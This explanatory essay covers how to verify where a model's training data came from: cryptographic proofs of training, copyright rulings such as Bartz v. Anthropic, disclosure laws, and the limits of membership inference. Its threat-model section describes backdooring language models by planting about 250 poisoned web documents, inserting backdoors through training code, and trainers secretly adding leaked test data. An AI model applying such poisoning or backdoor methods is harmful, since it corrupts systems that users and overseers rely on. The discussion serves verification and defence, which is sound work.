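# Threat Models for Training-Data Provenance: Illegitimate Data, Poisoned or Low-Quality Data, and Departures from the Training Procedure

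## What a provenance claim says and who might falsify it

A machine-learning model's behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The model's provenance is the history of which examples the developer used, where they came from, and what procedure turned them into the finished model. Regulators, customers and copyright holders all have reasons to care about that history, but they mostly have to take the developer's word for it. Models on public hubs such as Hugging Face come with model cards, short documents in which the publisher describes the model and how it was made. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that nothing prevents a publisher from lying in a model card.

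A provenance protocol replaces some of that trust with evidence. The trainer makes claims about how it trained the model, and the verifier, perhaps a regulator, an auditor or a customer, checks them. *PoT* (Sun and Zhang, 2023), a three-page workshop paper, describes an early protocol of this kind. Italy had just banned ChatGPT during a privacy investigation, and a group of artists had accused the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion of infringing copyright in millions of pictures. Sun and Zhang worried about trainers who use data they have no right to, about poor or tampered-with data, and about trainers who secretly depart from the agreed procedure.

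### How training turns data into weights

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. A large language model has billions of them. The trainer usually starts by filling the weights with random values, and training then repeats one small operation many times. The program takes a batch of examples from the dataset, runs the model on them and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the model's outputs lie from the right answers. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the program moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write one such step as

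$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \, \nabla \hat{L}(W_{i-1})$$

where $W_{i-1}$ stands for the weights before the step, $\hat{L}$ for the loss averaged over the batch, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) trained a version of the language model GPT-2 with 124 million weights. It was a small run by current standards, with 18,000 steps over about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and roughly half a million tokens in each batch. Every 1,000 steps they saved a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, as is routine in large training runs. Checkpoints are very useful for provenance because a verifier who holds two neighbouring ones can repeat the training between them without repeating the rest.

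Chance enters a training run in several places, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. A computer generates its "random" numbers by a fixed rule from a starting value, the seed, so anyone who has the seed can reproduce them. This would make the whole run repeatable, except that the hardware adds a little noise of its own. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) models each checkpoint as the previous one, plus the update that the procedure dictates, plus a noise term of limited size. A verifier who repeats some of the training therefore has to accept a result that is close but not identical. The tolerance has to be chosen carefully, because any allowance for hardware noise also lets a dishonest trainer depart from the procedure by that much.

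### The claim and its four parts

A provenance claim fits on one line:

$$W = A(D; r)$$

The weights $W$ come from running procedure $A$ on dataset $D$ with randomness $r$. Here $A$ covers the code, the design of the network, the starting point and settings such as the learning rate. $D$ is the declared dataset, the data the trainer says it used. A trainer who offers this line to a regulator or a customer is usually asking them to believe four things:

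1. The trainer obtained $D$ lawfully and had the right to train on it.
2. $D$ is fit for its purpose, and nobody has poisoned it, meaning that nobody has placed or altered records so that the model learns something an attacker wants.
3. $W$ really is what $A$ produces from $D$ and $r$.
4. Nothing undeclared entered, whether further data, weights with a hidden history or extra code.

Lawfulness and fitness are facts about the dataset. They would be true or false even if nobody ever trained a model on it, so recomputing cannot settle them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), makes a related distinction between computational integrity (the program really ran on this input) and data integrity (the input really came from the stated source). In the survey's example, a program fetches a weather report for New York. A proof can show that the report came from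 a particular website, but the report may still be wrong. The proof also does not show whether the website's owner allows training on the text.

The requirement that nothing undeclared entered is needed even when $W = A(D; r)$ holds, because many combinations of procedure, data and randomness can lead to the same weights. Choi and colleagues give the crudest case, in which a trainer declares the finished weights as the starting weights and trains for zero steps. The equation then holds for any dataset. It therefore supports the fourth statement only if the verifier also establishes what the starting weights were and who chose the randomness. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, the model owner publishes the initial checkpoint, the dataset, the training policy and the details needed for a replay before the outside provider begins. This prevents the zero-step trick but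 does not reveal what went into the initial checkpoint.

### A contractor and a public agency

Suppose a public agency hires a contractor to train a model that answers questions about welfare rules. The contractor declares one million documents, delivers the weights, and states that $W = A(D; r)$. This claim could be false in at least four ways.

The contractor copied 40,000 of the documents from a subscription archive whose licence forbids training. Everything else in the claim is accurate.

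The contractor might instead have gathered the documents in good faith from the public web, where a stranger had planted 250 of them. The model then behaves normally until a question contains a certain phrase, which makes it produce nonsense. Hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, such as this phrase, is called a backdoor.

The contractor might instead have trained on 600,000 documents and billed for a million to save on computing, which is called data subtraction. Choi and colleagues note that a trainer might also falsely claim to have included safety-related data, so saving money need not be the only motive.

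Another possibility is data addition, in which the contractor uses all one million documents but also adds the agency's acceptance test, which an employee leaked. The model then passes the test with a high score.

Suppose the agency had unlimited computing power and could repeat the entire run from the declared materials. It would detect the shortened run and the leaked test, because the repeated training would end at weights that differ from the original ones by more than noise can explain. It would not detect the pirated archive or the planted pages, because repeating the run would reproduce the same model, including the backdoor. The contractor could also hide the leaked test by first training a model on the test questions and then declaring that model as an ordinary starting point. The repeated run would then match, and the agency would discover the leak only if it asked where the starting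 weights came from.

### Hashes, commitments and proofs

Agencies have limited computing power, and few contractors want to hand over all their data. Cryptography helps with both problems, and most of the literature assumes that the reader knows the basic cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and for a secure hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. Hashing takes little computation compared with training. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed the files of Llama-3.1-405B, an open language model of almost 2,300 gigabytes, in about 32 minutes, and a model of 30 gigabytes in about one second.

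Before training starts, the contractor commits to its million documents by computing a short value from them and giving that value to the agency. The contractor then cannot swap a document without the agency noticing, and the agency cannot read the documents from the value. A bare hash gives only the first guarantee in full, because someone who guesses a document correctly can confirm the guess by hashing it. A proper commitment therefore mixes in a secret random number. A Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one, lets the contractor commit to the whole collection and later prove facts about single documents.

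A valid signature does not guarantee that the signed data is clean. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes signed hashes for datasets, training software and finished models, so that a trainer can detect changes made by an insider or someone on the network. This works only if the computers, operating systems and certificate authorities are all secure. Even then, if an attacker plants a document before the dataset's creator computes the hash, the poisoned version will carry a valid signature.

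A zero-knowledge proof lets the contractor prove a statement about the contents of the envelope without opening it. The two sides agree on a public check, and the contractor proves that it knows a secret input that passes. Here the secret input would include the documents, the seed and all the intermediate weights. The check would confirm that these match the commitments and that every step follows $A$. Formally, "zero knowledge" means that someone who does not know the secret could simulate proofs that nobody can distinguish from real ones, so the agency learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true.

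The value of a verdict depends on the protocol's completeness (an honest trainer passes) and soundness (a false claim fails, except with a small stated probability). Under Choi and colleagues' definition of a valid protocol, the verifier must accept a true record with probability at least $1 - \delta_1$ and reject a false one with probability at least $1 - \delta_2$, with both $\delta$s small. This allows honest trainers to fail occasionally, which is realistic given the hardware noise. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, require perfect completeness, so that an honest run always passes, and bound the probability that a run with $k$ or more invalid steps passes. Repetition can make such a probability very small. If one test catches a cheat only half the time, twenty independent tests all miss it about once in a million.

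A proof of training is sound only with respect to the particular statement it proves. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) assume an authenticated dataset and exclude from their threat model a trainer who forges or freely chooses the committed data. As they note, existing work on proofs of training makes the same assumption. The contractor with the pirated archive could therefore produce a flawless proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) narrows the gap somewhat by tying the commitment to a manifest of the data sources, preprocessing code and eligibility rules for records, but someone still has to establish that the manifest is true.

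### Sun and Zhang's pipeline

Sun and Zhang apply these tools to a setting with three parties. The trainer (OpenAI is their example) keeps its weights and training set private. The verifier is a government agency or data protection watchdog that everyone trusts to check honestly. The data owners, such as writers and artists or their representatives, have rights over records that the trainer may have used.

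The trainer first commits to the weights and dataset as a pair. It then proves to the verifier that the data meets a quality standard and that the training followed the prescribed procedure. If the proofs are valid, the verifier endorses the commitment. Any data owner can then ask whether a particular record is in the committed dataset, and the trainer must prove its answer. The time needed to check that proof does not grow with the size of the dataset. A verifier such as a government therefore does most of the computation involved in checking, and a data owner such as a novelist does little.

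It also means that the novelist's answer depends on the government's work. A proof that a novel is absent from the committed dataset applies to the model only if the model was trained on that dataset alone, and the endorsement is the novelist's only evidence that it was. If the agency was careless, the proof of absence is still valid but useless to the novelist. This dependence matters because the paper's experiments measure the membership proofs, while the proofs of data quality and of training are only outlined.

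The threat model covers three kinds of threat: illegitimate data, which infringes someone's rights; low-quality or poisoned data; and violations of the training procedure. It makes sense to separate the last two, as the contractor example suggests, because the culprit and the evidence are usually different.

Sun and Zhang's remaining category of threats concerns privacy. The verifier may try to infer the training data or the weights from what it receives. Data owners may use their queries to learn about the rest of the dataset, and the trainer may learn from a query about data the owner has kept private, such as an unpublished manuscript. Sun and Zhang assume that all parties, including attackers, run classical probabilistic polynomial-time algorithms. This means an attacker may use randomness and a great deal of computing power, but cannot search through an exponentially large number of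 keys or use a quantum computer.

Other protocols assign trust differently, so the word "verifier" can mislead readers who move between papers. Choi and colleagues let the verifier see the data, weights and code, and trust it to keep them secret. Tan and colleagues use "auditing" only when the verifier has access to the training data, and "certification" when it does not and the two sides distrust each other. Liu and Sharma assume a trusted verifier who knows the full starting state of the run, and a malicious trainer who controls the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage.

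### Who the adversary is

The trainer is the obvious suspect when a false claim concerns unlawful data or departures from the training procedure, because it knows what it did and gains from hiding it. Choi and colleagues model the trainer as a "covert adversary", one that lies only if it expects to avoid detection. This is a fairly optimistic assumption that suits a company with a reputation to lose. A check that catches most cheating may be enough to deter such a company, but a contractor close to bankruptcy might accept a higher risk of being caught.

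Poisoning is often done by a data supplier rather than the trainer. A data supplier is anyone whose content reaches the training set, including strangers who publish on the web. The trainer may be honest, and is then the one deceived. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 planted documents were enough to backdoor language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest models saw over twenty times more clean data than the smallest. For the largest, the planted text made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attacker in their study needs no access to the trainer's computers. They also mention outside contractors who write data for later stages of training as a possible source of poisoned data, but add that the feasibility of this route is less well studied.

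In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards body NIST (2025) sorts attackers by what they control, which is more useful than sorting them by job title. It distinguishes control of the training data, the model and the source code, and notes that backdoors can also enter through the code, particularly when a customer outsources the training. The agency's contractor could plant a backdoor this way without poisoning any of the one million documents.

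There are exceptions for each threat. A data broker may sell pirated text under a forged licence, in which case the trainer breaks the law without knowing it. An employee may sabotage a run without the employer's knowledge. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with training. And a trainer may poison its own dataset, declare every document and follow the procedure exactly. The equation $W = A(D; r)$ is then true, the commitments match, and if anyone discovers the backdoor, the trainer can blame a stranger on the web.

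### Two names with more than one meaning

Much of the work on "proof of learning" and some of the work on "proof of training" is about who owns a model rather than provenance. Jia and colleagues introduced proof of learning in 2021 partly for disputes over stolen models. The true owner can produce the checkpoints and batches that led to the final weights, and a thief cannot without doing as much work as the original training took. They also meant it for outsourced training, which is closer to provenance. Chang and colleagues use "proof of training" for ownership checks before a patent office or a court, and treat it as a synonym for "proof of learning". *PoLO* (2025) combines proof of learning with a chain of watermarks that the trainer embeds in the model, to prove ownership as well. Sun and Zhang's "proof of training", by contrast, is about where the data came from and whether the trainer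 followed the procedure.

The difference matters when reading security results. A thief has the finished weights but not the training history, and wants to fake that history with little computation. Jia and colleagues therefore count an attack as a success only if it takes fewer resources than honest training, and they assume that the attacker doesn't know the trainer's sources of randomness. Neither condition fits the agency's contractor, which ran the training, chose the seed, has every checkpoint, and may be willing to use more resources than an honest run if that hides the leaked test. Choi and colleagues therefore call the provenance problem strictly harder. A protocol that solves it can also serve as a proof of learning, but a scheme that is safe against thieves may offer little protection against whoever trained the model.

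## What makes training data illegitimate

The contractor in the welfare example broke a licence when it copied 40,000 documents, but the text of those documents would not reveal the breach. Under Sun and Zhang's simpler definition, data is illegitimate if some or all of it comes from proprietary sources and so violates the owners' copyright. But using proprietary text does not always violate copyright, because a trainer may have a licence, and the law sometimes permits training without one. The definition also leaves out personal data, even though the paper opens with Italy's privacy investigation of ChatGPT.

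A more careful definition is that a record is illegitimate if the trainer violated someone's legal rights by acquiring it, or by using it for the training in question. Legitimacy then depends on at least five things:

$$L = L(x, a, u, j, t)$$

Here $x$ is the content of the record, $a$ is how the trainer acquired it (including any terms the trainer accepted), $u$ is the use, $j$ is the law that applies and $t$ is the time. Suppose two trainers hold identical copies of a novel, but one bought it and the other downloaded it from a pirate site, and the law treats them differently. Then $x$ is the same for both trainers but $L$ differs, so no function of $x$ alone can compute $L$. Hashes and judgments based only on reading the text are functions of $x$, so they can't determine $L$ either. The agency could read all one million documents, recognise the articles from the subscription archive, and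 still not know what terms the contractor had accepted.

People use "illegitimate data" for several rather different situations:

| Situation | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pirated copy | The supplier had no right to distribute it | A novel from a "shadow library", a site that offers free downloads regardless of copyright |
| Lawful copy, no permission to train | Possibly nothing, depending on the exceptions in local copyright law | A purchased book or a public web page |
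| Licence breach | The trainer had permission and exceeded it | A commercial model trained on data licensed for research |
| Personal data used beyond its purpose | People supplied the data for something else | Family photos used for face recognition |
| Stolen data | Someone took it from a private system | Leaked customer files |

The photo example comes from a real case that the US Federal Trade Commission settled in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The customers had uploaded the pictures willingly, but the Commission alleged that the company had misled them about face recognition. The settlement required the company to delete the resulting models and some of the data.

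### One book, bought and pirated

A court has considered a case almost exactly like that of the two identical novels, except that one company held both copies. *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, concerned the books that Anthropic used to train its Claude models. Between early 2021 and July 2022, the company downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections. It later became reluctant to train on them, and from 2024 it bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Six titles by the three authors who sued were among both the downloads and the scanned books.

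Anthropic's defence was fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Judge William Alsup applied these factors separately to each kind of copy, and reached three conclusions in June 2025:

- Training on the books was fair use. He found it highly transformative, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users any infringing text.
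- Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each digital file replaced a print copy and stayed inside the company.
- Downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not fair use. All four factors counted against it.

Buying a book later did not remove Anthropic's liability for having downloaded a pirated copy, though the judge thought it might reduce the damages. He also considered it irrelevant whether a pirated book ended up in a training set. Anthropic had kept pirated books that it had decided never to train on, and he held that keeping them in its library was itself an unlawful use.

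This is a problem for provenance protocols, which mostly support claims about the declared dataset. Anthropic could have proved that it never trained on a certain pirated novel, and it would still have been liable to the novelist.

The case ended in a $1.5 billion settlement. According to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement*, a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and the deal sets no precedent for other companies. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that rights holders claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works. After legal fees and costs, the payment is about $3,127 per work, which author and publisher usually split. Many pirated books were ineligible because nobody had registered their copyright, another fact that a reader could not discover from the text. Three notices of appeal followed in August 2026, two from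 law firms about fees and one from a class member who objects to the exclusion of unregistered books, among other things.

### How far the piracy ruling reaches

Alsup went further in one passage, doubting that anyone could justify pirating a book that was on sale, even if they trained on it immediately and then deleted it. But he said he did not need to decide the case on that basis, so the passage is not part of the holding.

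Two days later, another judge of the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, treated the issue differently. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), thirteen authors sued Meta over books used to train its Llama models. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but the talks went badly, partly because publishers often didn't hold the rights to license books for training. In spring 2023, Meta decided to train on works it had already downloaded from the shadow library LibGen. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *How Kadrey seeks to become Bartz II* (2025) explains that the plaintiffs argued these downloads were an infringement separate from the training, and lost.

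Judge Vince Chhabria reluctantly ruled for Meta on the training claim. He thought that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing books. But the thirteen authors had offered no evidence that this would happen in the market for their books. He therefore limited the ruling to those authors and wrote that it "does not stand for the proposition" that Meta's training was lawful.

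If Chhabria is right about market harm, even a perfect history of the dataset would not be enough to determine whether the training was lawful. Two trainers could acquire the same books in the same way and get different verdicts because one model competes with the books and the other doesn't. A provenance record can supply the values of $a$ and $t$, and part of $u$, but someone still has to apply the law to them.

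By June 2026 the authors suing Meta had asked for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. MLex, a legal news service, reports that the case now also includes claims about BitTorrent, a file-sharing method in which people typically upload pieces of a file to others while downloading it. Meta may therefore be liable for distributing books even if it was entitled to train on them. In New York, OpenAI has asked a judge for summary judgment in a large group of copyright cases. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in a brief filed there that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. No US appeals court has yet settled that point for generative models.

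### Rulings that turn on the use or the place

The first US appeals court ruling on fair use and AI training came on 29 September 2026, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the court that ROSS, a start-up that built a search engine for court opinions, had infringed copyright. The opinions were free to use, but ROSS trained its system partly on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for the rival service Westlaw. ROSS's use of the headnotes for a very similar purpose and its intent to compete with Westlaw weighed against it.

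ROSS paid a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos, and LegalEase and a subcontractor turned thousands of headnotes into questions. On appeal, ROSS did not contest that their copying counted as its own. A record listing LegalEase as the source of the memos would have been accurate but would not have shown this copying, so a record of sources has to go back to the original material.

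The case also shows that a text's wording can be good evidence of its source. The trial judge compared 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and the underlying opinions. For 2,243 of them, he found the question so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. This worked because the wording was distinctive and could only have come from Westlaw. The same comparison would not show where someone obtained a widely sold novel, since every copy has the same text.

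The ruling may not apply to chatbots, because the ROSS system retrieved existing passages and wrote nothing new. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), the Authors Alliance, which favours broad fair use, criticises how the court handled "merger". Under this rule, copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

In November 2025, two European courts reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. The High Court in London rejected most of Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. It held that the model's weights did not store Getty's photographs and so were not an infringing copy of them. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training itself, for lack of evidence that it took place in the United Kingdom. A week later, a Munich court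 ruled on a case that GEMA, the German music rights society, had brought against OpenAI. It held that OpenAI's models contained copies of nine song lyrics, since simple prompts could reproduce them, and that Germany's exception for text and data mining did not cover this.

In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court ruled against a photographer whose picture LAION, a research group, had downloaded in 2021 to build an image dataset. The website's terms, written in ordinary prose, prohibited automated downloading, but the court held that such a reservation of rights had to be machine-readable by the technical standards of 2021. Downloading the same picture under the same terms might be illegal today, because software can now read prose much better.

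### Consent that ends after training

The legitimacy of training on personal data can also change over time. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can withdraw their consent, but this does not make earlier processing unlawful. Suppose a hospital trains a model on a patient's scans in March, with her consent as the legal basis, and she withdraws that consent in June. The March training remains legitimate, but training a new version on the same scans in July would be illegitimate, even though neither the scans nor the way the hospital got them has changed. Whether the hospital may keep using the March model is a harder question, and depends partly on whether someone could extract her data from it.

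A cryptographic commitment to the dataset would be the same in March and July. The verifier would need the date of the withdrawal and the date of each training run.

Website owners change their minds on a much larger scale. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, examined 14,000 web domains for *Consent in Crisis* (2024). Many sites publish a file, robots.txt, that lists which pages crawlers may visit. In about a year, new restrictions in these files barred crawlers from roughly 5% of all the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. A crawler that collected a page in 2022 may have complied with the site's robots.txt at the time, even if the file forbade the same visit in 2024. These files are not always legally binding, but a trainer who claims to have respected them needs to know what they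 contained on the day of the crawl.

### Datasets with the wrong licence

A trainer may also check the listed licence carefully and still be misled. In *A Large-Scale Audit of Dataset Licensing and Attribution in AI*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators for the same initiative and compared the licences they found with those listed on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets, and more than half of the licences they listed were wrong.

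Those figures concern the licence that the dataset's creators chose, but the creators may have had no right to license the underlying text. The initiative later audited nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. It found that fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that restrict commercial use. So even a correct dataset licence often doesn't show what the original source allowed.

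A trainer who relies on a false licence in good faith can still infringe, because a licensor can't grant a right it never had. Alsup noted in *Bartz* that courts judge a use objectively and that bad faith matters for wilfulness, which affects the damages. The trainer's belief may therefore reduce the penalty, so a record should separate what the licence permitted from what the trainer had reason to believe.

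### What developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, providers list the main public datasets, describe other sources, and name the domains that supplied the most scraped content. Large providers name the top 10% by volume, and smaller companies name the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is fewer. Providers don't have to list individual works, so a novelist may not be able to tell from the summary whether her book was used.

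California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, the collection period, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. Because the summary describes datasets as a whole, a developer can state that some material is copyrighted and some is licensed without revealing which.

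Both laws rely on the developer's own statement. According to a recital in the AI Act, the EU's AI Office should check that providers have met the duty, but should not examine the training data work by work. The Commission can demand further information and evaluate a model, so a false summary carries some risk. China's technical requirements for generative AI services, first issued in February 2024, come closer to what a provenance protocol needs. Providers must keep collection records for data they gather themselves, licences for open datasets, and contracts for data they buy, though they may still carry out the accompanying assessment themselves. None of these regimes routinely requires an independent check of where the data came from before a model is released.

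Voluntary schemes have the same weakness. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose, depends on self-reported data. They also note that the proposed standards for documenting datasets help with communication rather than verification.

In practice, the strongest check is a lawsuit, which comes late. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026), a judge ordered Meta on 19 October 2026 to identify the people who decided to download or torrent two shadow libraries. Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that has since been deleted. The first of those downloads was four years before the order.

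### What a protocol has to record

Anthropic's preparation of its books shows why the record has to start before training. According to the *Bartz* order, the company removed material such as headers, footers and page numbers from each selected book, and it could delete one copy if a book appeared twice. This cleaning can erase small differences between a scanned page and a pirated e-book that might have hinted at the source. After a duplicate is deleted, the remaining text might come from either the purchased copy or the pirated one. Statistical tests may later suggest that a model was trained on the book, and a membership proof can show that the text was in the declared dataset, but neither can establish which copy the text came from.

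For each record, then, the trainer would have to note at the time of collection:

- the original source, as well as any broker or contractor in between;
- the date, and the country where the copying took place;
- the manner of acquisition, such as purchase, crawling, torrenting or a gift from users;
- the licence, terms of use or consent in force on that date, with a saved copy of the wording.

Later events need entries too, including withdrawals of consent, each training run that used the record, and what happened to copies the trainer never used. Anthropic resisted giving the court this sort of information. It produced a spreadsheet showing the composition of its training mixes, then took it back. Alsup counted the missing information against the company. He also declined to approve copies that engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training, because he could not tell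 from the evidence what they were for.

A commitment to each log entry would keep the trainer from rewriting it after a lawsuit begins, but the entry may have been false from the start. A bookseller's invoice or a licence signed by the rights holder is better evidence than the trainer's own log, because to fake one the trainer would need to forge the document or find an accomplice.

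## Testing a finished model for undeclared data

A trainer who has pirated a novel can leave it out of the declared dataset. The novelist has no invoices or training record to examine, and usually no access to the weights. She can do little more than send text to the model and study what comes back.

Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to make a statistical guess about whether a given record was in its training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested it on classifiers trained by commercial services from Google and Amazon. They trained a second model to distinguish the target classifier's predictions on its training records from those on new records. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where learning that someone is in the data reveals something private. They were concerned with privacy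 leaks, but data owners now hope to use similar tests as evidence against a trainer, who has an incentive to dispute the result.

### From a loss to a verdict

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To test a passage $x$ of $n$ tokens, the tester computes the model's average loss on it:

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Training lowers a model's loss on the records it uses, so a low loss on a passage suggests that the passage was in the training data. But a nursery rhyme or a standard software licence has a low loss in almost any model. The tester therefore needs to compare the loss with that of a similar model trained without the passage. Usually no such model exists, so testers use substitutes. Some subtract the loss of a second, unrelated language model. Others divide the loss by the passage's compressed size,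 because repetitive text is easy both to compress and to predict. The Min-K% test uses only the least likely tokens in the passage, on the theory that text outside the training data contains more tokens that the model rates as very unlikely.

The tester then sets a threshold and labels every passage beyond it a member. The true-positive rate is the share of passages used in training that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unused passages that it flags. A looser threshold raises both. Researchers often summarise the test's performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUC, which is the probability that a random member looks more like a member than a random non-member does. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

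Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, measured how well current tests work under fairly favorable conditions. They fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion weights for three passes over known text from sources such as Wikipedia and PubMed, then ran nine tests, including a control that never queried the model. With a common lightweight fine-tuning method, the average AUC was between 0.66 and 0.69, depending on the source. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the average test caught only 4% to 6% of the members. The best test, which compares the model with a second model, caught 12% to 20%. They note that pretraining is harder to test because a model typically trains on each record only once.

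### A 1% error rate and four million articles

Even a false-positive rate of 1% can be very misleading when the trainer used few of the candidate records. Suppose the subscription archive from the welfare example holds four million articles, of which the contractor copied 40,000. The publisher tests the whole archive with a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 20%, about the best that Ertan and colleagues measured.

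The test flags 8,000 of the 40,000 copied articles. It also flags 39,600 of the 3,960,000 that the contractor never touched. Only about one flagged article in six is a real case of copying. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of the candidates were used,

$$\Pr(\text{used} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The same test looks much better if the publisher has other evidence to start from. Say server logs narrow the suspects to 80,000 articles, half of which the contractor copied. The test then flags 8,000 copied articles and 400 innocent ones, so 95% of its accusations are right.

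The publisher might instead argue that the total number of flagged articles proves the contractor copied something, even if nobody can say which articles. If the contractor had copied nothing, the test should have flagged about 40,000 articles in the archive, but it flagged 47,600. With four million independent trials, chance would almost never produce such an excess.

That argument holds if the false-positive rate really is 1%. If the rate is 1.19%, the test would flag 47,600 articles in an archive that the contractor had never opened.

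### Why the error rate is unknown

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can supply the missing number for a large commercial model. Their argument has roughly these premises:

1. A model's behaviour on a record is convincing evidence of use only if that behaviour would be unlikely had the model not trained on the record.
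2. Measuring how unlikely it would be requires models trained in the same way on the same data, minus the record.
3. Outsiders know neither the data nor the procedure, and even with both, retraining a large model many times would cost far too much.
4. Testing the real model on other records, ones it certainly never saw, is no substitute, because those records differ from the disputed one.

The accuser therefore can't bound the false-positive rate, so the trainer can always reply that the result was a fluke.

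The second premise requires a false-positive rate averaged over possible models, but testing other records gives a rate averaged over records. Zhang and colleagues show with a toy example that the two rates can differ. Suppose that a model trained without a certain novel would, by luck, have a low loss on it half the time, and would always have a high loss on every other unseen novel. An accuser who tests the other novels would find no false positives, even though the false-positive rate for the disputed novel is 50%. This example is contrived, but it would be hard to rule out a milder version of the problem for a real book.

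There is more evidence for the fourth premise. Testers often use records published after training ended as known non-members, so members and non-members differ in date. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only the model's text output. The test gives the model the first half of a document, samples 50 or 100 continuations, and measures how much of the real second half they cover with matching runs of words. It reached an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-4 when comparing Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after March 2024. When Hallinan and colleagues compared old and new versions of the same articles, which removes most of the difference in topic, the AUC fell to 0.57.

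Some of that fall may have occurred because two versions of an article share text, so a model that had memorised the old version would also reproduce parts of the new one. For the largest LLaMA model, the AUC stayed at 0.64 in both comparisons, though the AUC of a plain loss test on the same model fell from 0.74 to 0.57. Still, a publisher who had seen only the 0.84 result would badly overestimate how well the test works.

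Differences in length between members (functions in the training data) and non-members can distort a membership test's results, as differences in date can. *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested detection methods on 1,000 Python functions from a known training set and 1,000 newer ones from GitHub. The members averaged 14 lines and the non-members 25. Nearly all the older tests scored below 0.5, so they were wrong more often than right. The paper's own method, which ignores tokens that Python's grammar dictates, such as closing brackets, scored about 0.6. But a test that scores below 0.5 is still informative, because its verdicts can be reversed. On Pythia, one of the four models, the plain loss test scored 0.384, or 0.616 when reversed, which is slightly above the new method's 0.613. At its best threshold, the new method also missed 66% to 87% of the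 longer member functions and far fewer of the short ones, so it may be detecting length as much as membership.

Near-copies would be a problem even for a tester with perfectly matched records. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests frequently flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They imagine an auditor presenting a test result to a jury, and the accused company replying with the test's error rate on near-copies. A test may also flag a novel that people widely review, summarise and quote online, even if the model never trained on the book itself.

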